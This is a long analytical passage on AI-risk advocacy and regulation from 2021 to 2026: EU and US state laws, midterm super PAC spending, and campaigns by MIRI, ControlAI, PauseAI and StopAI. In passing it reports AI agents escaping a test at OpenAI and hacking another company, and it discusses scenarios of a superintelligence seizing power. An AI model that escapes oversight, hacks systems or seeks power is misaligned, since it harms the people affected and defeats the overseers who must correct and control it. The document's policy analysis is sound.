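Open letters are not binding, so AI-risk groups also tried to get their demands into law. They had early success in the European Union. A veto stopped their most ambitious American bill in 2024, but several states later passed weaker versions. In 2026, donors who wanted stricter rules spent tens of millions of dollars on the US midterm elections. Politicians friendly to the AI industry did badly, but by early December Congress had passed no binding rules for the most powerful systems.

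### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use, with strict rules for software that ranked job applicants and almost none for spam filters. A large language model has no single use, so its developer would have had few duties. A small firm that built such a model into a tool for ranking applicants would have had to meet all the rules, even though it could not inspect the model or change how it worked.

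The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised this gap in a comment on the draft in August 2021 and asked legislators to cover general-purpose systems. The text then changed several times:

- In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between member states, added general-purpose systems to the draft, but mainly to exempt them.
- In May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed duties for their developers.
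- In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate rules on "foundation models", which other firms adapt to many uses.
- In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against binding duties.
- In December 2023 negotiators agreed on two levels of duties.

Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must usually document them and give information to the firms that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties took effect in August 2025.

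The French proposal came six months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release can't be why general-purpose models were included in the law. It is probably why the final rules were fairly strong. FLI's early written request is better evidence of influence than most lobbyists can offer, but many others wanted the same thing. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and more than 50 other experts also asked Parliament to cover these models, only weeks after Gebru had rejected FLI's pause letter. Small software firms had an obvious interest in moving duties to the companies that made the models.

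One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, lists models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible systemic risks. Those terms come from AI safety research, though no single group can claim them. A recital creates no duty by itself, but European officials now use that list when they decide which risks a developer must assess.

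### California's SB 1047

In California an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by helping to write it and organising support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored Senate Bill 1047 with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, and Economic Security California Action, which worked mainly on poverty and corporate power. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024.

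The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, pay an outside auditor to check each year that they followed it, and keep the ability to shut the model down. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that killed many people or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

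The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. After they were made, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9.

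OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the most powerful Democrat in California's delegation to Congress. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. Opponents also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI models and might profit from compulsory audits. In July, after this criticism, he said he would give up his stake, which resolved the conflict of interest.

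Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A small model that helps to run a hospital might do more damage than an enormous one that drafts emails. Supporters answered that the largest models are the hardest to regulate by use because nobody has seen their abilities before. Newsom's objection was reasonable but probably not decisive, because a year later he signed a law that kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but changed the duties considerably.

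### The state laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, report incidents and leave employees free to raise concerns. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Action Fund. This time Anthropic endorsed the bill.

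New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wanted it to forbid the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is also narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

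| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required and published | Required and published | Required and published |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Report of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
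| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1m | $1m, then $3m |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's rules about planning and reporting but dropped those that would have let officials or auditors interfere with a company's decisions. It also lowered the fines. A developer that used $500 million of computing power to train a model could have faced a first fine of $50 million under SB 1047, but faces at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

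Even the surviving duties partly repeated promises that companies had already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety plans. The laws make such promises harder to drop, which may matter if a company faces pressure from a competitor. The laws also give other states a text to copy. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a proposal by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, that would require published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees. Fiefia withdrew it in 2026 but plans to try again.

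AI-risk groups deserve a fair amount of credit for these laws. They helped write the bill that started the debate, and two of its three sponsors worked on its successor. But Newsom's own experts chose which parts could pass, and the companies' objections did much to keep the others out.

### Policy fellows in Washington

AI-risk donors also paid for people to work in government. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in public offices and pays their salaries. Its fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on congressional committees dealing with AI, and for senators leading work on AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. They also feared a licensing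 system that would protect leading companies from new competitors. Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it took no positions on policy and that its donors had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but if people who fear catastrophe are more likely to apply, the programme can still spread their priorities without instructing anyone. A congressional aide may cover technology along with several other subjects, so an office that gets a free specialist will probably rely on that person's sense of what is urgent.

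Little evidence suggests that the fellows changed a statute. Congress never created the licensing system that the critics expected. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through a scientific association.

Another Politico report that month had better evidence of influence. It found that the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and to share safety test results. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its head, Jason Matheny, had previously worked in Biden's White House. RAND defended its research as independent.

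President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already used the same number, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and the main federal bill of 2026 later did too. A figure like this is easy to trace through later texts, and its reuse shows how an adviser can have an effect long after a change of government. Nobody outside the drafting process can tell whether RAND, another adviser or an official proposed it first.

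### Britain's summit and AI institute

Advisers from the AI-risk field had more influence in Britain. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a £100 million government taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier Hogarth had called in a newspaper essay for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board. The taskforce also arranged to work with the Center for AI Safety and with ARC Evals, the group that became METR.

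Sunak held an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models before and after companies release them. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety presented such institutes as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma: a government knows too little about a new technology to regulate it immediately, but if it waits, the technology may become too widespread to control. An institute with its own researchers should help the government learn enough to regulate sooner.

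Sunak had other reasons to act. He wanted Britain to have a leading role in a new industry, and after ChatGPT most governments felt they needed an AI policy. But without these advisers he might well have chosen a different subject for his summit. The unions and charities that complained about being excluded were asking for a summit on jobs and discrimination.

The institute has also outlasted the government that created it. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. *Transformer*'s "The AI midterms have already begun" reports that its next interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Companies still let the institute test their models voluntarily, and no British law obliges anyone to heed its experts.

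### The election committees of 2026

AI safety was a tiny cause in the 2024 elections. The Center for AI Policy (2024), a lobbying group in Washington, sent candidates a questionnaire and endorsed two of them. The AI industry was the first to put large sums into elections. In August 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC network with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Marc Andreessen had already argued against nearly all AI regulation in his accelerationist manifesto.

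Leading the Future wanted one set of national rules instead of fifty sets of state rules. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 on advertisements that seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Leading the Future's advertisements likewise discussed immigration or the economy. The method works partly by intimidation, because legislators who see a colleague support regulation and then lose to heavy hostile advertising may decide to keep quiet.

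Opponents set up their own groups. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which supports candidates of both parties who want stricter rules. Anthropic provides much of its funding. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage calls populist, attack politicians close to the industry. In Gage's account, populists worry mainly about who controls AI, not the technology itself, so many of their donors and voters may not fear human extinction.

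| Network | Main donors | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25m) | At least $54m spent | 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40m), Dario Amodei, AI researchers | More than $63m spent, by its own count | 10 of the 17 candidates it supported won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | $11.7m raised by mid-October | All 5 of its general-election targets lost |
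| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | $4m in spending announced in October | All 6 of its targets lost |

Estimates of the total vary. Gage's early count was $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the other. It covered independent expenditures, the money committees spend directly for or against candidates, reported by 6 November. The table's spending figures for the two largest networks, taken from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, add up to at least $117 million. The difference is probably due to late reports, gifts to other committees and advertisements that don't legally count as independent expenditures. Leading the Future also raised much more than it spent. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which used election filings, puts Leading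 the Future's funds at $125 million and Public First's at $80 million.

Both counts show that the industry's critics spent more, but neither side's spending was large by the standards of 2026. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million and the cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the two parties' main committees and allied super PACs raised about $3.5 billion. The AI networks' $117 million was about 3% of that.

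### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target because of the RAISE Act. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped Bores because he had been far from the front of a crowded field. The network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

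In the most expensive direct contest of the year, the safety side spent nearly twice as much as the industry and lost. The industry gained little from winning. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. OpenAI's employees were so angry about the campaign that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only prominent Democratic donor, let it be known that he regretted giving. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September.

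The campaign also prompted donations to its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor and effective altruist, told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that he gave because he feared politicians would stop speaking about AI if a rich and ruthless group targeted them.

### Whether safety money won

The 11 defeats that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim are weak evidence that their advertisements worked, because an organisation that picks the weakest opponents will have an excellent record either way. Four of the targets were House Republicans who had won by less than four percentage points in 2024: Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan. They would probably have lost anyway in such a good year for Democrats.

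Public First's results are a better test because it supported both parties. Four Democrats it backed won in November: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener. Of the five Republicans in Gage's account, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The industry's candidates followed the same pattern. Leading the Future backed the Republicans Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout, who all lost, and an allied group backed three more Republicans who lost Senate races. The Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported, kept his seat in Florida by defeating Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First had backed.

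All five Democrats won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost, whichever side's AI money supported them. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result far better than the source of the money did.

Party cannot explain the result of a contest between two Democrats. In Los Angeles, Guardrails Alliance opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez and spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts the group's combined spending against Gomez and Flint at more than $1 million. The Gomez race is the group's best evidence of influence, though he was already vulnerable. In 2022, long before AI committees existed, he had beaten another Democrat by less than three points. Wiener also won in safely Democratic San Francisco, but he was a well-known state senator before Public First gave $3 million to a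 committee that supported him.

Most of the money had gone to earlier contests. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a count by The Intercept, published just before the election, which found that the two largest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also found that both networks had largely withdrawn from general elections. November's results are therefore weak evidence of what their money can do. Leading the Future's 41 wins are no better as evidence, because most of its candidates had safe seats.

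The money may have had more effect on what politicians were willing to say. A year earlier, many had reason to fear the industry's $100 million. By November, candidates could expect help if they supported regulation and attacks if they took the industry's money. Some took the money and still supported regulation. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI laws that its donors opposed. It spent another $200,000 to help Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a bill requiring AI companies to keep an off switch. Moran now co-chairs the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

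The effect of the super PACs is hard to separate from that of public opinion, which was moving the same way. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted by NDTV Profit, expected members of Congress to fear voters much more than pro-AI spending.

### Data centres and the exit poll

Voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, and some campaigners treated this as a vote against AI. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Opponents also had local concerns. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described by its researchers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed data centres in their community. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10%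 higher bills, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

The same survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background. Opposition to data centres may have changed how people voted, or people who had already turned against Trump may have disliked data centres more because he praised them.

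An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about extinction would give the same answer. It also set a low bar, since in the poll's early results, published by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Voters most often named the economy as their single most important issue, followed by the state of democracy.

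NBC and CBS both reported a majority for AI and data centres, but they used the same poll, which AP, the news agency, shares with six television networks. The poll combined about 75,000 interviews by phone and online with about 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. Some of the online participants were not a random sample, because they came from a panel that recruits partly through advertising, and the pollsters had to adjust for this. The wording of the question is a much bigger problem.

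CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but most of those opponents still voted Republican. This is evidence against the view that the issue decided the election. The poll is good evidence that AI companies had become unpopular, but it does not show that voters chose candidates because of AI-risk organisations' warnings.

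### Federal law and the voluntary accord

Supporters of AI regulation won their clearest federal victory on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI-risk groups had campaigned against the ban, but so had child-safety groups, state attorneys general and Republican governors, who had far more influence with a Republican Senate.

The Trump administration then tried other ways to get the same result. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its plan covered children, electricity costs, copyright,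 censorship and education, none of which is about losing control of an AI system.

In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have overridden many state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, days after news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company.

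The FRONTIER Act would bring back much of SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists compulsory incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments among the act's requirements. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have, and one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable when their agents hack someone. Other bills would ban superintelligence.

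These ideas are close to what the AI-risk groups wanted in 2024, but the hacking was stronger evidence for them than anything lobbyists had offered, so the groups can claim only part of the credit.

After the election Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The outline she released on 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Industry groups want a single standard because companies sell the same model in every state. Fiefia, who calls three years "a lifetime in AI", objects that even a three-year override would stop states from responding to new dangers.

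The administration has preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each signatory is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside evaluator and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text specifies no common auditor or standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and help decide what the evaluation covers.

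The accord contains more outside checking than SB 53 requires, but companies cannot be fined for ignoring it, as they can for breaking SB 53. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that might hold the industry back. It also reports that legislators had not agreed on which proposals to put in a final bill or whether federal rules should override state ones.

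Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

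## Campaigns to halt or slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Most of the bills before Congress and the state legislatures would let companies keep building more powerful AI under supervision. A smaller set of groups wants governments to stop or at least slow that work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supplied much of the argument for a halt, ControlAI presented it to legislators, and PauseAI and StopAI held street protests. These groups had little effect on policy before the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and a researcher at Anthropic resigned in protest.

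### MIRI's turn from research to politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign FLI's pause letter of March 2023 because he thought it asked for far too little. A week later, in Time magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track every advanced chip and, as a last resort, bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. He accepted that this might lead to war because he thought everyone would die otherwise. Some readers took this as a call to violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant lawful force by states under a treaty, not attacks by individuals.

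He had been much gloomier a year earlier. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly a joke, but MIRI's main research programme had failed by then and it had no other plan it believed in.

The public's reaction in 2023 gave MIRI some hope. The Time article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, while other senators took notes. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) set out three objectives in order of priority: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, public communication, mainly to support that goal, and research. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch",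 meaning the laws and technical means to impose one later. It thought this plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, recorded her disagreement in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that work on safety standards would do more than philosophical arguments to persuade governments' scientific advisers. She expected little success with regulation within one to three years, and the weak state laws of 2025 support that prediction. But the heads of AI companies, whom she hoped to influence with research, called for a slower pace only after a public scandal.

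By May 2024, MIRI's goal was to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide, an objective that *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) summarises as "Shut it Down". MIRI ended that year with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years. It did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund persuasion. Because MIRI is a charity, it works with groups that can lobby more freely.

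### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book in September 2025. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year that followed, report that it became an instant bestseller and that the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio all praised it. MIRI had already published a free summary of its position, written separately from the book. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give five main points:

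1. AI progress will not stop at human ability. In Go, programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best within about a year.
2. A superintelligence will probably act as if it has goals.
3. Those goals will probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can prevent this if they respond forcefully enough.

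The first four points closely follow the Singularity Institute's argument for Friendly AI, but MIRI now concludes that nobody should build such a machine, because nobody knows how to give it the right goals.

The third point is the most disputed. Today's models mostly do what people ask, and engineers correct many of their faults. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this experience comes from systems too weak to take over the world. A method that works on weak systems might fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and nobody would get a second attempt. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objected that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Their book instead compares AI to space probes that have failed far from Earth after passing every test on the ground.

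Which comparison fits depends on whether anything important changes as systems get stronger. One important change is that a strong system could succeed in seizing power, and engineers cannot safely test how it would behave with that opportunity. This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it does not make disaster nearly certain.

A much lower risk of extinction could still justify a halt. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares claims that many AI researchers now accept at least a 10% chance of extinction from a rush to superintelligence. By the earlier calculation, a one-year pause saves lives on balance if it cuts that risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, so removing most of a 10% risk would justify a halt of several years.

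### The draft treaty

In November 2025 four members of MIRI's technical governance team, led by Aaron Scher, published "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence". They imagined a coalition led by the United States and China, which would not have to trust each other. The agreement would work as follows:

1. Computing threshold. Members ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ can go ahead under monitoring.
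2. Registered chips. Owners must declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored building. Members also track new chips from the factory onwards.
3. Inspection. Inspectors check that the chips are either switched off or doing permitted work, such as running existing models.
4. Research limits. Members prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.
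5. Enforcement. Members can put economic pressure on a country that breaks the rules. If that fails, they can sabotage or attack the facility.

The threshold is low. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 20 times the limit, and California's SB 53 begins to apply only at 10²⁶.

The first two rules work together. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, sixteen hidden chips would need about 18 days to reach 10²² calculations, but almost five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A cheat with 1,600 chips could pass that limit in 18 days, but would have to acquire them unnoticed and find at least a megawatt of electricity to run them. The treaty is feasible only because the most powerful AI now needs thousands of chips. When the Singularity Institute argued against a ban in 2012, it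 assumed that a "few computers" would be enough.

### Objections to a worldwide halt

The usual objection is that China would refuse to sign an agreement, or would sign and cheat. MIRI's answer is inspection, which the supply of chips makes more plausible than it sounds. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* notes that the necessary machines cost tens of billions of dollars, come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. Whether China would want to cheat depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. If they expect it to kill their own people, they gain nothing by building it in secret, but if they put the risk at 1%, they might well try.

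American legislators disagree about China too. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reproduces an observer's notes from an autumn 2026 Senate hearing on rogue AI. One senator thought a tightly controlled communist state would never let AI go rogue, so there was no real race. Another said China was not concerned with human life.

A more technical objection is that limits on computing power become weaker over time. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* makes this point about campaigns against data centres, since engineers can improve models by finding better methods without using more chips. If better methods tripled the value of each calculation every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what had once required 2.7 × 10²⁵, more than GPT-4 needed. The treaty's ban on certain research is meant to prevent this, but it is also the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors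 can count chips but can't easily detect a mathematician working out a better method at home.

The threat of force worries people who otherwise support a treaty. MIRI replies that a country that fears extinction might attack a foreign data centre anyway, so agreeing on clear rules in advance would make a war caused by misunderstanding less likely. This makes sense for countries that join the treaty, but a nuclear power that stayed outside would not have accepted those rules, and attacking its data centres could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

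It is also unclear when the halt would end. MIRI would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but it doubts that regulators could recognise when doing so had become safe. Soares has suggested that researchers work instead on enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains in software, because success would be easier to recognise and the risks much lower. Many voters would support the halt as a simple safety measure, but its designers' long-term hopes are those of the transhumanists of the 1990s.

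Scher and colleagues concede that no government yet has the political will for such an agreement. MIRI has tried to create that will with advertising as well as argument. In November 2026 it launched the campaign "Do Not Accept", with a film intended for cinemas and posters planned for New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) complained that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. Most people already agree that extinction is bad, so an advertisement that shows only this tells them nothing new. Another reader thought the film was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of killer AI.

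### ControlAI and the legislators

ControlAI meets politicians in private and then asks them to support its position in public. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its staff member Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, many of whom knew little about AI. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The signers included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

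A hundred signatures is a good result for a small organisation. Asking politicians for a public commitment also has a clear advantage over only briefing them, because journalists and voters can see who made it. But politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and the two Houses of Parliament alone have more than 1,400 members. A backbencher's signature does not oblige the government to act, and Britain still has no law of the kind the signers asked for.

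### PauseAI's local groups

PauseAI tries to show politicians that ordinary voters care about AI risk. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, its appeal to donors, argues that regulation of advanced AI is more likely to succeed with an organised public behind it, and that almost nobody else is building an international movement. Local groups hold protests, hand out leaflets and write to legislators. In the comments on the appeal, one volunteer said that members compare the replies to their emails and that experienced members accompany beginners to their first meeting with a politician. The volunteer felt unsuited to the work and was unsure how to measure its effects, but thought it worth doing because so few others were doing it.

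The movement has been short of money. A reader of the appeal asked how PauseAI would tell local organisers that it had funds only until October. In *AMA*, Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, a separate organisation, gave a budget for early 2025 equivalent to about $300,000 a year, nearly all of it for salaries. MIRI spent roughly 20 times as much in 2024. The two PauseAI organisations have since split. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* calls the split acrimonious and sides with the international group, but still advises Americans who want to help to consider joining the American one.

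MIRI has also tried to organise a march on Washington, which it will hold only if 100,000 people pledge to come. This condition lets people sign up without risking a small turnout, though pledging online is much easier than travelling to the capital.

### StopAI and civil disobedience

StopAI thinks marches and letters are too slow. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a StopAI activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that lasted about a month. Two other men held a similar protest at Google DeepMind in London. The hunger strikers hoped that a visible sacrifice would convince people the danger was real, but none of the companies stopped its work.

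Others have since taken up direct action. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026. In London, a group called Pull The Plug interrupts industry events and posts the videos online. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, one activist's outburst at a conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram. That is a large audience for a group of about 300 people, but likes do not show that anyone changed their mind.

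Disruption also carries risks for the rest of the movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its offices in 2025 over a purported threat from a member of StopAI, a group that had promised non-violence. In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home. PauseAI condemned the attack, writing that violence "is antithetical to everything we stand for". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the attack may have been foreseeable, because technical experts had raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. This claim is hard to test against a single attack, but the advice to offer frightened people something useful and lawful to do is sensible either way.

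*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), by a local reporter in San Francisco, describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates' warnings and their willingness to take drastic measures. Advocates can sincerely expect a catastrophe and still reject such measures, though critics could conclude that they don't really believe their own warnings. They still have to ask which tactics would prevent the catastrophe, and a blockade may do more harm than good if it loses the movement one sympathetic senator.

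### How the groups compare

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, November 2026) surveys grassroots AI safety groups. Most of the groups wrote their own entries and nobody checked them independently, so the survey is a better guide to what they want than to what they have achieved. Gates, who founded the campaign group Humans in Control, argues that grassroots work may be the most underfunded part of AI safety and needs money within weeks. The groups' small budgets support the claim of underfunding, but to show that more money would produce results, someone would have to compare similar places with and without an active group.

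The table combines figures from several sources and years. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Group | Main method | Size | Money | How it hopes to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Book, advertising, treaty research | – | $16m in reserve at the end of 2024 | Convince the major powers to agree to a halt |
| ControlAI | Private briefings | Over 100 British parliamentarians signed by December 2025 | – | Get legislators to commit themselves in public |
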